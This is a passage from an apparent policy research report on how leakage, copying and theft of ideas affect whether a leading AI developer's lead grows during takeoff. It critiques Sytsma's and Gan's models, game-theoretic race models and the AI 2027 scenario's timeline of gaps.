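Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive value of a. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years when a was positive and 14.5 years when it wasn't, though a few leaders needed only three years. Even these fast cases are slower than a one-year takeoff, partly because the model covers whole economies rather than research inside a laboratory.

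### One coefficient and its range

Sytsma doesn't report how often runs with positive values of a and runs with negative values reached a 100-fold gap, but the published figures allow an estimate. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own unless otherwise credited.

Because the draws were uniform between −0.30 and 0.50, about 2,500 runs should have had a positive a and about 1,500 a negative one. Dividing the 1,942 and 82 successes by these totals gives:

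- **Positive a:** about 78% reached a 100-fold gap.
- **Negative a:** about 5% reached a 100-fold gap.

Within Sytsma's ranges, a positive a always makes the lead self-reinforcing, so every run that converged must have had a negative a. This means about 56% of the runs with a negative a converged. A reader who is confident that ideas will leak faster than AI improves itself would therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about one run in twenty, rather than one in two. A reader confident of the opposite would expect that gap in nearly four in five.

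The average of 51% across all runs mostly reflects the choice to put five-eighths of the range above zero. If the success rates for positive and negative values had stayed the same, the average would have been about 42% with the two equally likely, and about 13% with only a tenth of the values positive. By comparison, Sytsma found that lowering the threshold from a 100-fold to a 50-fold gap changed the share by only about one percentage point.

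The fastest leakage Sytsma allows, at the bottom of the range (−0.30), halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. Sytsma based this limit on studies of how quickly research results lose their value, which put the loss at about 15% a year. That figure is only loosely connected to leakage, because a discovery can lose value when something better replaces it, even if no rival learns it, and a rival can learn a method while it is still valuable.

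AI forecasters often assume much faster copying. Gan's follower copies about 10.6% of the gap each month, which corresponds to *a* ≈ −1.3, though Gan measures capability on a different scale. If *a* had been drawn from a range of −1.3 to 0.50, only 28% of the draws would have been positive, and between 22% and 26% of runs would have reached a 100-fold gap, about half the share Sytsma found.

Hardware also strongly affects the outcome in the runs where ideas leak. If chips had never run short, about 86% of the runs with a negative a would have met the condition for a growing lead, because β and ρ are usually large compared with a and b. Only about 44% of them diverged in the simulation. In most of the others, chip shortages stopped the self-reinforcing growth before it could overcome the leakage.

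### Where the upper limit comes from

The top of the range, 0.50, is meant to represent a leader whose AI has automated AI research. This is a strong assumption compared with the report's own example of an "intelligence explosion", in which Sytsma sets a to only 0.1. Half of the simulated runs used a value above 0.1.

Sytsma derived the limit from Forethought's work by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. They guess that automated research might shorten this to a month or two, and offer it only as a ballpark figure. Sytsma took progress to become four times as fast, so that the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 a year over a follower without automated research. He then assumed that half of software progress improves the economy's technology in general, and that a quarter of the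 speed-up survives as a lasting gap after leakage:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

He rounded this down to 0.50. He cites evidence that algorithms account for about 40% to 60% of progress at the frontier, which supports the factor of a half but not the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up survives leakage. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be 0.21, and if half survived, it would be 1.05. The simulation's most extreme case of self-improvement therefore also depends on a guess about leakage.

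Another problem is that Sytsma uses the 0.53 as a, which the equation multiplies by the size of the gap. The 0.53 is the difference between the leader's growth rate and the follower's, so it is the kind of quantity that φ stands for. Both φ and a are rates per year, so checking the units doesn't reveal the substitution. Using the 0.53 as a gives the same growth as using it as φ only when the gap is about 1, with the leader 2.7 times as good as the follower.

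Suppose the leader starts with technology 28% better than the follower's, a gap of 0.25. If the leader's growth rate stays 0.53 a year higher, the ratio between their technologies reaches 100 after about eight years and roughly 50,000 after twenty. If a is instead 0.50, the ratio reaches 100 after about six years. After twenty, it would have more than 2,000 digits, which no technology could reach.

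Sytsma's threshold comes long before such absurd numbers, and the leader crosses it either way if the difference in growth lasts. But a difference in growth rates that comes from automated research should end, or at least shrink, once the follower automates its research too. If that happened after a year, the leader in the example would be only about 2.2 times as good, and the speed-up would not widen the gap further. With a positive a, the lead would keep growing after both blocs had automated their research, but the calculation behind the 0.53 is no reason to expect that.

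A different argument for growing leads might come from Forethought's model by Davidson and Houlden, which describes one developer whose AI has automated software research, with its compute held fixed. If r, the returns to research, is above 1, the developer's progress accelerates as its software improves. A developer with better software then progresses faster than one with worse software, even though both have automated their research.

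Applied to two such developers with no leakage between them, the model implies that for a small lead:

a = p × (1 − 1/r) × the growth rate of software

The parameter p measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. If r is 1, a is zero, no matter how much automation has sped up research. If r is below 1, a is negative and the lead shrinks even if no ideas leak. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that r will be above 1 when AI first automates research.

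Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*, so a developer with twice as much software progress behind it advances only about 3.5% faster. But software is by then improving at eight times its recent pace, so *a* still starts at about 1.1 a year, twice Sytsma's upper limit. It doesn't stay at that level, because they assume that *r* falls as software approaches the limits of what any algorithm can do. On their median values, *r* drops to 1 after about seven doublings of software, which takes roughly two and a half months.

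In that time, the feedback widens a small lead by only about 15%. After that, a is negative, because the leader starts running out of improvements before the follower does. At the top of their range for r, 3.6, the feedback would widen a small gap roughly thirtyfold before a became negative, so a large self-reinforcing lead is possible. But that lead would come from a few months of extraordinary progress, which a constant a over twenty years represents poorly.

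A small lead can still be dangerous for the follower. With the median values, most of the danger comes from the initial eightfold jump in speed, which only the leader has until its rival also automates research. How long the leader keeps this advantage depends on the calendar lag between them and on what leaks in the meantime.

### If a wider gap makes copying easier

The simulation also keeps the parameter *a* fixed as the gap grows. Sytsma notes in a footnote that followers might instead catch up faster when they are further behind. Fewer leads would then grow, and those that did would approach "a very large, but finite, gap" rather than widening forever. An appendix adds that copying might speed up when gaps are large, because there is more to gain, and slow down near the frontier.

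The finite gap need not be very large. Suppose a is 0.50 and the follower also copies as in Nelson and Phelps's share-of-gap model, with a diffusion rate of F. Leaving out deployment and hardware, the technology equation becomes:

dx/dt = 0.5x − F(eˣ − 1)

The new term is small when the blocs are close, but it grows much faster than the leader's advantage does. If F is 0.1 a year, the lead stops growing when the leader's technology is about 14 times as good as the follower's. Even an F of 0.023 would stop it at 100 times. Without this copying, the same initial lead would pass 100 times in about six years and keep growing.

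This example uses the form of copying that helps a distant follower most. In the logistic form, a leader with a large enough advantage could still pull away without limit. The choice between these forms could matter as much to Sytsma's result as the sign of *a*, because the 100-fold threshold lies where the two forms differ most.

### Trying to stop a lead that has already grown

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and expansion. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

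| Policy | Strength | Positive a | Negative a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked well against leads that had grown through investment and deployment, but badly against leads with a self-reinforcing advantage in technology. When medium-strength denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 4.9 years if a was negative and 0.9 years if a was positive.

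Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When a was positive, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower applied it early, compared with 11.5% if the follower waited for a fivefold gap. Timing mattered less when a was negative. Strong denial then worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points, and the strength of the denial made a large difference.

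Another reason the policies did poorly against a positive a is that they were mild. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulation range up to 0.50. A reduction of that size would make only 12% of those values negative, which is close to the 11.5% of cases in which the policy worked. The match may be partly a coincidence, since denial also weakens the other feedbacks and can delay a 100-fold gap beyond year 20 without changing the sign of a. But a policy that lowered a more would presumably have done better.

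Neither policy represents a follower that copies more by hiring the leader's staff, distilling its models or stealing its methods. In the technology equation, faster copying lowers *a* in the same way as slower research by the leader. An extra copying rate of 0.50 per year, enough to halve a gap in about 17 months, would cancel even the largest positive value in Sytsma's range. The leader could still pull ahead through deployment and hardware, but denial was able to stop those leads.

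## A model in which the follower copies part of the gap each month

Where Sytsma combines leakage and AI self-improvement in one coefficient, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives copying a term of its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* is mainly about how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, such as Plan A in *AI 2040*. To answer that, Gan needed an equation for a follower:

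follower's speed = own research + d × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here d is the monthly diffusion rate. If the follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and the second term becomes zero.

The follower's own research speeds up during takeoff because its compute grows and its AI improves. Its compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so compute growth alone doubles the pace every year. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 on Gan's capability scale as at 0. The leader follows the same rules but copies nobody. Each country counts as a single developer in this model. A separate model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), covers competing companies.

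### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Suppose two developers each advance one unit a month, with the follower six units, or six months, behind. The follower gets 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying, so it copies about 13% of the gap each month. If the leader then stops, the follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less to copy. After six months, when it would have caught up at its old speed, it still has 1.9 units to go and is moving at less than half that speed. It takes about 12 months to catch up.

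Gan's formula gives this result for any mixture of research and copying, as long as the follower's own research speed, a, stays constant. G is the gap when the leader halts.

1. With the leader halted, the gap shrinks each month by a + d × (the remaining gap).
2. The remaining gap plus a/d therefore shrinks at a constant percentage rate, and after t months it equals (G + a/d) × e^(−dt).
3. The follower catches up when the remaining gap is zero. This happens at the time T for which e^(dT) = 1 + dG/a.

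If u stands for dG/a, the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, then:

T = ln(1 + u)/d

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace moved at a + dG, so its lag was G/(a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves a formula that depends only on u:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing. It rises without limit as copying becomes more important, and a follower that did no research of its own would never quite catch up with a halted leader.

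The difference between six months and twelve matters to people who want to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time to make their models safer. A country with a six-month lead might think it could take only six months of extra time on its own. On Gan's numbers it could take twelve, though it would have no lead left at the end.

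### From a judgment about China to a diffusion rate

Gan's two main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. In it, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months. They thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

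The formula can be solved for the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, given the lead and the catch-up time. The table shows this share for a catch-up time of 12 months. Gan reports all the values in the table except the diffusion rates, which follow from the same formula.

| American lead | Catch-up time ÷ lead | Ratio of copying to own research (u) | Share of progress copied | Diffusion rate per month |
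|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

When a follower would need a year to reach the leader's current level on its own, a shorter lead implies more copying. If that follower is only four months behind, it must be getting most of its speed from the leader.

The results are sensitive to small changes in the two judgments. The diffusion rate varies more than threefold within the AI Futures Project's own range for the lead. The phrase "about a year" adds further uncertainty. With a six-month lead, the follower would copy 68% of its progress if the catch-up time were 10 months, and 87% if it were 14 months.

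These calculations assume constant speeds. Gan also fitted the full model, in which research accelerates, to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. In that version, the follower copies 10.6% of the gap each month, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start. When Gan assumed a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the figures rose only slightly, to 11.2% and 82%. The diffusion rate therefore mostly follows from the AI Futures Project's two judgments, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

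### How far behind the follower finishes

Gan concentrates on what happens when the leader pauses or slows. The published parameters can also be used to calculate how far behind the follower would be if the leader never slowed. In the table, the follower starts six months behind, its own research is set to the value Gan fitted, and only the diffusion rate varies.

| Share of the gap copied each month | Follower's capability when the leader reaches 1 | Follower's lag at that point |
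|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | 19 months |
| 5.3% | 0.22 | 8 months |
| 10.6% (Gan's value) | 0.36 | 5 months |
| 21.3% | 0.51 | 3 months |

Copying helps this follower a great deal. Without it, the follower wouldn't even have automated machine-learning engineering by the time the leader's AI surpassed human scientists. But at Gan's rate, it does only slightly better than under a fixed six-month lag, which would leave it at 0.29. Even if it copied twice as fast, it would be only about halfway up the scale.

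The gap grows because the leader's progress becomes about 28 times as fast over the 18 months while the diffusion rate stays the same. By the end of takeoff, the follower would need to copy about fifty times as fast as Gan assumes to hold the gap at its original 0.058. A forecaster can therefore accept that China gets four-fifths of its progress from the United States and still predict a large American lead.

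### Less copying can mean a longer or shorter catch-up

In Gan's model, if American developers improved their security enough to halve the diffusion rate, the time China would need to catch up with a halted leader would rise from 12 months to 14.9. The increase is only about a quarter because China depends mainly on its own research for the last part of the catch-up, when there is little left to copy.

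Slowing the follower's own research also helps the leader. Cutting the follower's research speed by 25% lengthens the catch-up to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months. Gan uses these two changes to represent restrictions on hardware, but does not address what any of the measures would cost or whether they would work.

Suppose that nobody improves security, but new evidence shows that China was copying less than people thought. It is still six months behind and keeping pace, so it must be doing more of its own research and would catch up sooner. The next table shows Gan's results for followers that all start six months behind.

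| Share of follower's initial progress copied | Speed of own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 0%, with as much compute as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The follower in the fourth row has half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had six months earlier, so it repeats the leader's last six months of progress in exactly six months. A follower with the same compute as the leader needs 4.4 months.

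An observer who knows only that China is six months behind can't tell these followers apart. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins*, an earlier analysis, explained a similar lag of three to six months without mentioning copying. It estimated that the United States had five times as much AI compute as China but divided it among many companies, so China might partly offset its shortage by concentrating its chips in one project. If the amount and division of compute explain most of the lag, China would need much less than a year to catch up.

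Estimates of compute also cast doubt on Gan's figure for the follower's own research. In the Forethought essay *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Gan's leader does research 7.6 times as fast as the follower, as if the follower had less than a fiftieth of the leader's compute. Parrack estimates that the United States as a whole has nine times China's compute, but on Gan's assumptions even that would make American research only three times as fast.

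With Parrack's figure of 1.9, a follower that is six months behind and keeping pace would copy only about a quarter of its progress and catch up in roughly seven months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year could still be right if Chinese researchers get much less out of each chip, or if they rely on American ideas in ways that would take time to undo. But a government that planned a 12-month pause based on that estimate would take a considerable risk.

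The catch-up time can also change while the capability gap stays the same. If both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, a follower that secretly restarts will do its own research faster the longer it has waited. In Gan's model, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and 5.7 after two years. This decline is the "clock" in the paper's title. The catch-up time falls proportionally more for a follower that copies nothing, from 6.0 months to 1.7 after two years, because more compute speeds up research but, in this model, does not speed up copying.

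A fixed limit on delay does not account for these changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) used the same one-year judgment to set such a limit, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. That companion model has no equation for the rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's catch-up time drops to 9.9 months at one point even if the leader never slows down, so a leader that waited until then to pause would have less than a year before the follower caught up.

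### Overtaken, but first to finish

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves toward (v − a)/d, where a is again the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a, because copying can narrow the gap but can't take the follower past the leader. In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, but about 0.86% would be enough to avoid being overtaken. This share is so low again because the follower's own research is very slow.

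The follower does overtake the leader if the leader stops completely for long enough. Gan considers an agreed pause of 36 months in which the follower cheats from the first day and the leader observes the pause until it ends. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

The follower loses because it has nobody to copy once it is ahead. Under Gan's equations, it reaches only about 0.21 in the next two years. The leader then restarts with 64 times as much compute as it had when the pause began, which makes its research eight times as fast. It passes the follower in under two months and completes its takeoff in 3.6 months instead of 18.

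Cheating did not get the follower to the final milestone first, so by that standard its lead was not decisive. But the follower had the more capable AI for more than two years, and it might have used that time to attack the leader's computer systems or force the leader to make concessions. Gan's analysis of agreements assumes that being overtaken is itself a serious loss, though Gan acknowledges that the capability equations don't establish this.

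The leader's comeback also depends on the doubtful figure for the speed of the follower's own research. If this research ran at a quarter of the leader's speed instead of about an eighth, the follower would finish first, in about month 38. At the speed Parrack's estimate implies, the follower would finish in about month 28, well before the leader was due to restart. It would then have a decisive lead on either definition.

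### A rate that nobody has measured

Gan describes the diffusion figures as results of the model rather than measurements and calls for empirical work. One way to look for copying is to check whether developers improve more when their rivals are further ahead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares language models' scores in different categories of ability and finds that developers improve most where they are behind, as Gan's equation would predict.

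However, developers may catch up in their weak areas because improvement is easier there, without learning anything from rivals. When the analysis separates a developer's own previous score from the best rival's score, a stronger rival doesn't predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect is −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, so it could easily be zero. This is only weak evidence against copying, because the analysis also removes changes common to all developers in each quarter, which would include most of the effect of an idea that quickly reached everyone.

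The scale is also a problem because nobody can look up a real model's position on an index from 0 to 1. Gan's 10.6% is a share of the distance on this scale, but copying could instead close a share of the gap in research productivity, where AI gains a tenfold advantage over the course of takeoff. Refitted to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, such a model would leave the follower a little above 0.4 at the finish instead of 0.36, and less than four months behind. The two versions give almost the same results when the gap is small, so it would be hard to tell them apart with today's evidence.

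Gan also keeps the diffusion rate constant however little research the follower does. If Cohen and Levinthal's findings about companies apply here, a follower whose research was as weak as Gan's fit implies would probably struggle to copy so much. If the follower's research is stronger than that, the fitted catch-up time is probably too long.

A constant rate also represents leakage as a steady flow and leaves out sudden thefts. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, copying algorithmic secrets or distilling American models. A leader that had counted on twelve months to respond would have no time left if a theft closed the whole gap.

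## Games in which research is shared or hidden

In the simulations described so far, leakage changes how fast a follower learns but not how hard any developer works. Real developers may respond to leakage by changing their plans. A leader gains less by rushing if it can't keep its ideas to itself, but it may rush more if it sees a rival close behind. Game theorists study such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

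A rival can also learn from a public demonstration, for example, how much progress the leader has made, without learning any of its methods. The oldest models of AI races are about this kind of knowledge.

### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

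A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

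A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. But less hostile teams can benefit from openness. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

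When the teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster. If its rival had stolen some of its methods before the race began, cutting the lead to 0.3, the risk would be 70%. Two level teams would take no precautions. The teams in this model never copy each other, but the formula suggests that leakage could make a leader less careful by bringing a follower closer.

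*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. The better-performing team usually wins, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how often. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and a 73% chance at 10.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn what remains to be done. Openness about progress might therefore reduce risk early in AI development and increase it near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared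 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and set off no comparable race. But secrecy led the United States to overestimate the Soviet missile programme, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had built four. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and knowledge (public or private).

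Physicists published important results on nuclear fission while an atomic bomb still seemed distant. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, when success looked closer. If AI developers do the same, their ideas will leak more slowly just when the leader is speeding up, and takeoff models that keep the diffusion rate constant will not capture this change.

### When every finding is published at once

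In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks what would happen if competing labs shared their methods completely. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants to finish takeoff early, both to profit sooner and to improve its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that finishes a year before its two rivals, who finish at the same time, wins the prize 55% of the time. But faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would leave every lab with nothing.

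In Gan's model, the racing labs finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which sets the share of compute that maximises the labs' combined payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an AI Futures Project example, then chose how strongly the prize rewards an early finish so that the labs would race at that speed. The model's result is how much the labs would slow down under other rules.

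A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 9% of its current value, for example from 25% to 27%. Under the common rule, a lab accepts a month's delay for an improvement of only 0.25%. Most of the difference arises because a lab that finishes sooner takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, whereas the labs' chances stay the same if they all speed up together. A racing lab also ignores two-thirds of the danger its research creates, because that part falls on the other two labs.

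If every lab instead publishes every finding immediately, a lab that does more research brings all three labs' finishing dates forward equally, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three. Its extra work has a third of the effect of all three labs increasing their research together. This is true of both the earlier profits and the added danger, so each lab weighs the two in the same proportion as the common rule does. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace without anyone limiting their speed.

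Publication works here because it makes capability research less rewarding. At the coordinated pace, the labs spend an average of 0.06% of their compute on capability research, compared with 50% when they race. Their compute still doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. Companies seem unlikely to buy so many chips while doing so little research, unless revenue from customers paid for them.

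Gan calls immediate publication an ideal that real releases fall short of, because labs publish late, keep some findings private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Publishing late lets a lab keep part of its head start. On Gan's numbers, a lab that finished three months before two level rivals would win the prize 38% of the time, above one in three but far below the 55% for a full year.

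The labs in this model also have equal compute. A lab with many more chips could turn the same published findings into a finished AI system sooner than the others, so it could still gain by speeding up. Every lab also has to publish, because a lab that published alone would help its rivals without learning anything from them.

### When a lead stays hidden until deployment

Firms may also be able to slow down without sharing any methods, if each can see when another speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety improves at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible progress in capability. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

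The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If the danger is low enough, a firm gains by racing whatever its rival does, so pacing can't last. If the danger is very high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag and that they stay hidden until then. If a firm secretly starts to race, its rival can't respond until the lag has passed. By then the cheater has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between racing speed and pacing speed. The rival starts racing too, but it can't close the gap, because both firms have the same maximum speed.

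At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the deployment lag is within a certain limit. Beyond that limit, the extra profit from a hidden lead exceeds the cost of the race and the risk that follow, which favours cheating.

How long the limit is depends on the danger. Suppose a year of racing would multiply a firm's profits by 2.7 if its rival stood still, but that profits grow only about 5% a year if both race. Safety improves at half the racing speed, and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits:

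| Risk of disaster per year while AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 5% | 7 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 20% | 40 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for takeoff. In this version of the model, AI is dangerous only once a firm deploys it, although a system that automates research could cause a disaster inside the company that built it. The maximum speed also never rises, but during takeoff the same lag would hide more and more progress. A lag that was harmless before could then become long enough to make cheating worthwhile.

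Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having firms let outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. This would show rivals how capable a model is without showing them how to build it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent audits of safety controls, but Gan points out that it doesn't require the companies to publish the results.

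In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot restart once they stop, and find that better visibility doesn't always help. If news of a stop travels too slowly, an equilibrium exists in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But if each firm has some doubt that the other would ever stop, faster news can give both a reason to wait for the other to go first. When trust is at an intermediate level, improving visibility can therefore make an early stop impossible before further improvement makes it possible again.

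### Whether leakage slows the race

Evenly matched teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model abandon all precautions, whereas labs that share everything in Gan's model slow almost to a halt. The models differ in whether a developer that has drawn level can then pull ahead. A team that cuts corners keeps all the speed it gains in the first model, but its rivals benefit immediately in Gan's. A single theft is closer to the first model, because it brings the follower nearer but either side can still pull ahead with its next discovery. Continuous leakage is closer to Gan's model.

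*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects in a model of two countries that choose whether to race or pause. The winner's advantage is smaller if the loser also benefits from the winner's AI, and a smaller advantage allows a mutual pause to be stable even if losing control of AI would do less harm. The temptation to race is greatest when the countries' capabilities are nearly level. Leakage could reduce both the winner's advantage and the capability gap, so its overall effect depends on which changes more.

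The effect of leaks on takeoff speed may also depend on how many developers are in the race. Leaked methods could let a company or country compete if it had previously lacked only the ideas. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab shortens takeoff from 18 months to less than 15, while making the prize half as sensitive to finishing dates lengthens it to 29. If leakage did both, the second effect would be stronger. By Gan's formula, it would take about seven labs to bring the race back to its original speed.

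That calculation assumes the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may not race harder, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated. Leaks probably draw in fewer new competitors if chips are scarce.

A leader can also share its ideas to keep a rival out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The shared knowledge leaves the follower able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. If ideas leak instead, the follower gains similar knowledge without promising to give up the dangerous research.

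Barro and Sala-i-Martin worried that easy copying would discourage invention. In Gan's model, discouraging capability research is an advantage, because competing labs do too much of it. The advantage would shrink if companies also cut safety research, or if a foreign rival that ignored the danger took the lead. Gan's labs always devote 5% of their compute to safety and face no foreign rival, so the model can't show how large either problem would be.

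If leakage slows the race, it reduces a decisive lead by more than a diffusion rate alone would indicate, because the same lag is a smaller share of a longer takeoff. Six months is a third of an 18-month takeoff but only about a fifth of a 29-month one. A forecaster who raises the diffusion rate but leaves the leader's speed unchanged would then overestimate the leader's final lead. If leakage instead brings in more competitors or makes the leader hurry, the same forecaster would underestimate the leader's speed and perhaps its final lead.

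## AI 2027: a fixed lag, spies and one theft

Scenario writers choose the players' strategies themselves, whereas in a game-theoretic model the players choose, and they decide month by month what leaks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this for two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, that do more and more of its research. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

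The story has no equation for leakage, but its dated events amount to a detailed set of assumptions about it.

### From six months to two

In AI 2027, other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. By mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The Chinese government then begins to merge the country's AI research. Companies share ideas first, and later model weights and data centres, so research within China is almost fully shared. Most new chips go to one huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies also continue to steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, as they have for years.

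This isn't enough to close the gap, because DeepCent's weaker models give its researchers less help. Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's weights but thinks it may succeed only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders could take Agent-1 immediately, but they decide to wait for something better. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

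The table lists the gaps in the story. The multipliers are AI R&D progress multipliers.

| Date in the story | Leader | Follower | Stated gap | Cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain | Other AI companies | 3–9 months | Starting assumption |
| Mid-2026 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | About 6 months | DeepCent has fewer chips and weaker models |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | No figure, but both have Agent-2 | China steals the weights |
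| July 2027 | OpenBrain | Other US companies | New products approach OpenBrain's January model | OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain (multiplier 25) | DeepCent (multiplier 10) | 2 months | DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute |
| September and October 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | 2 months | No change |
| November 2027, race ending | OpenBrain | DeepCent | 3 months | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 |
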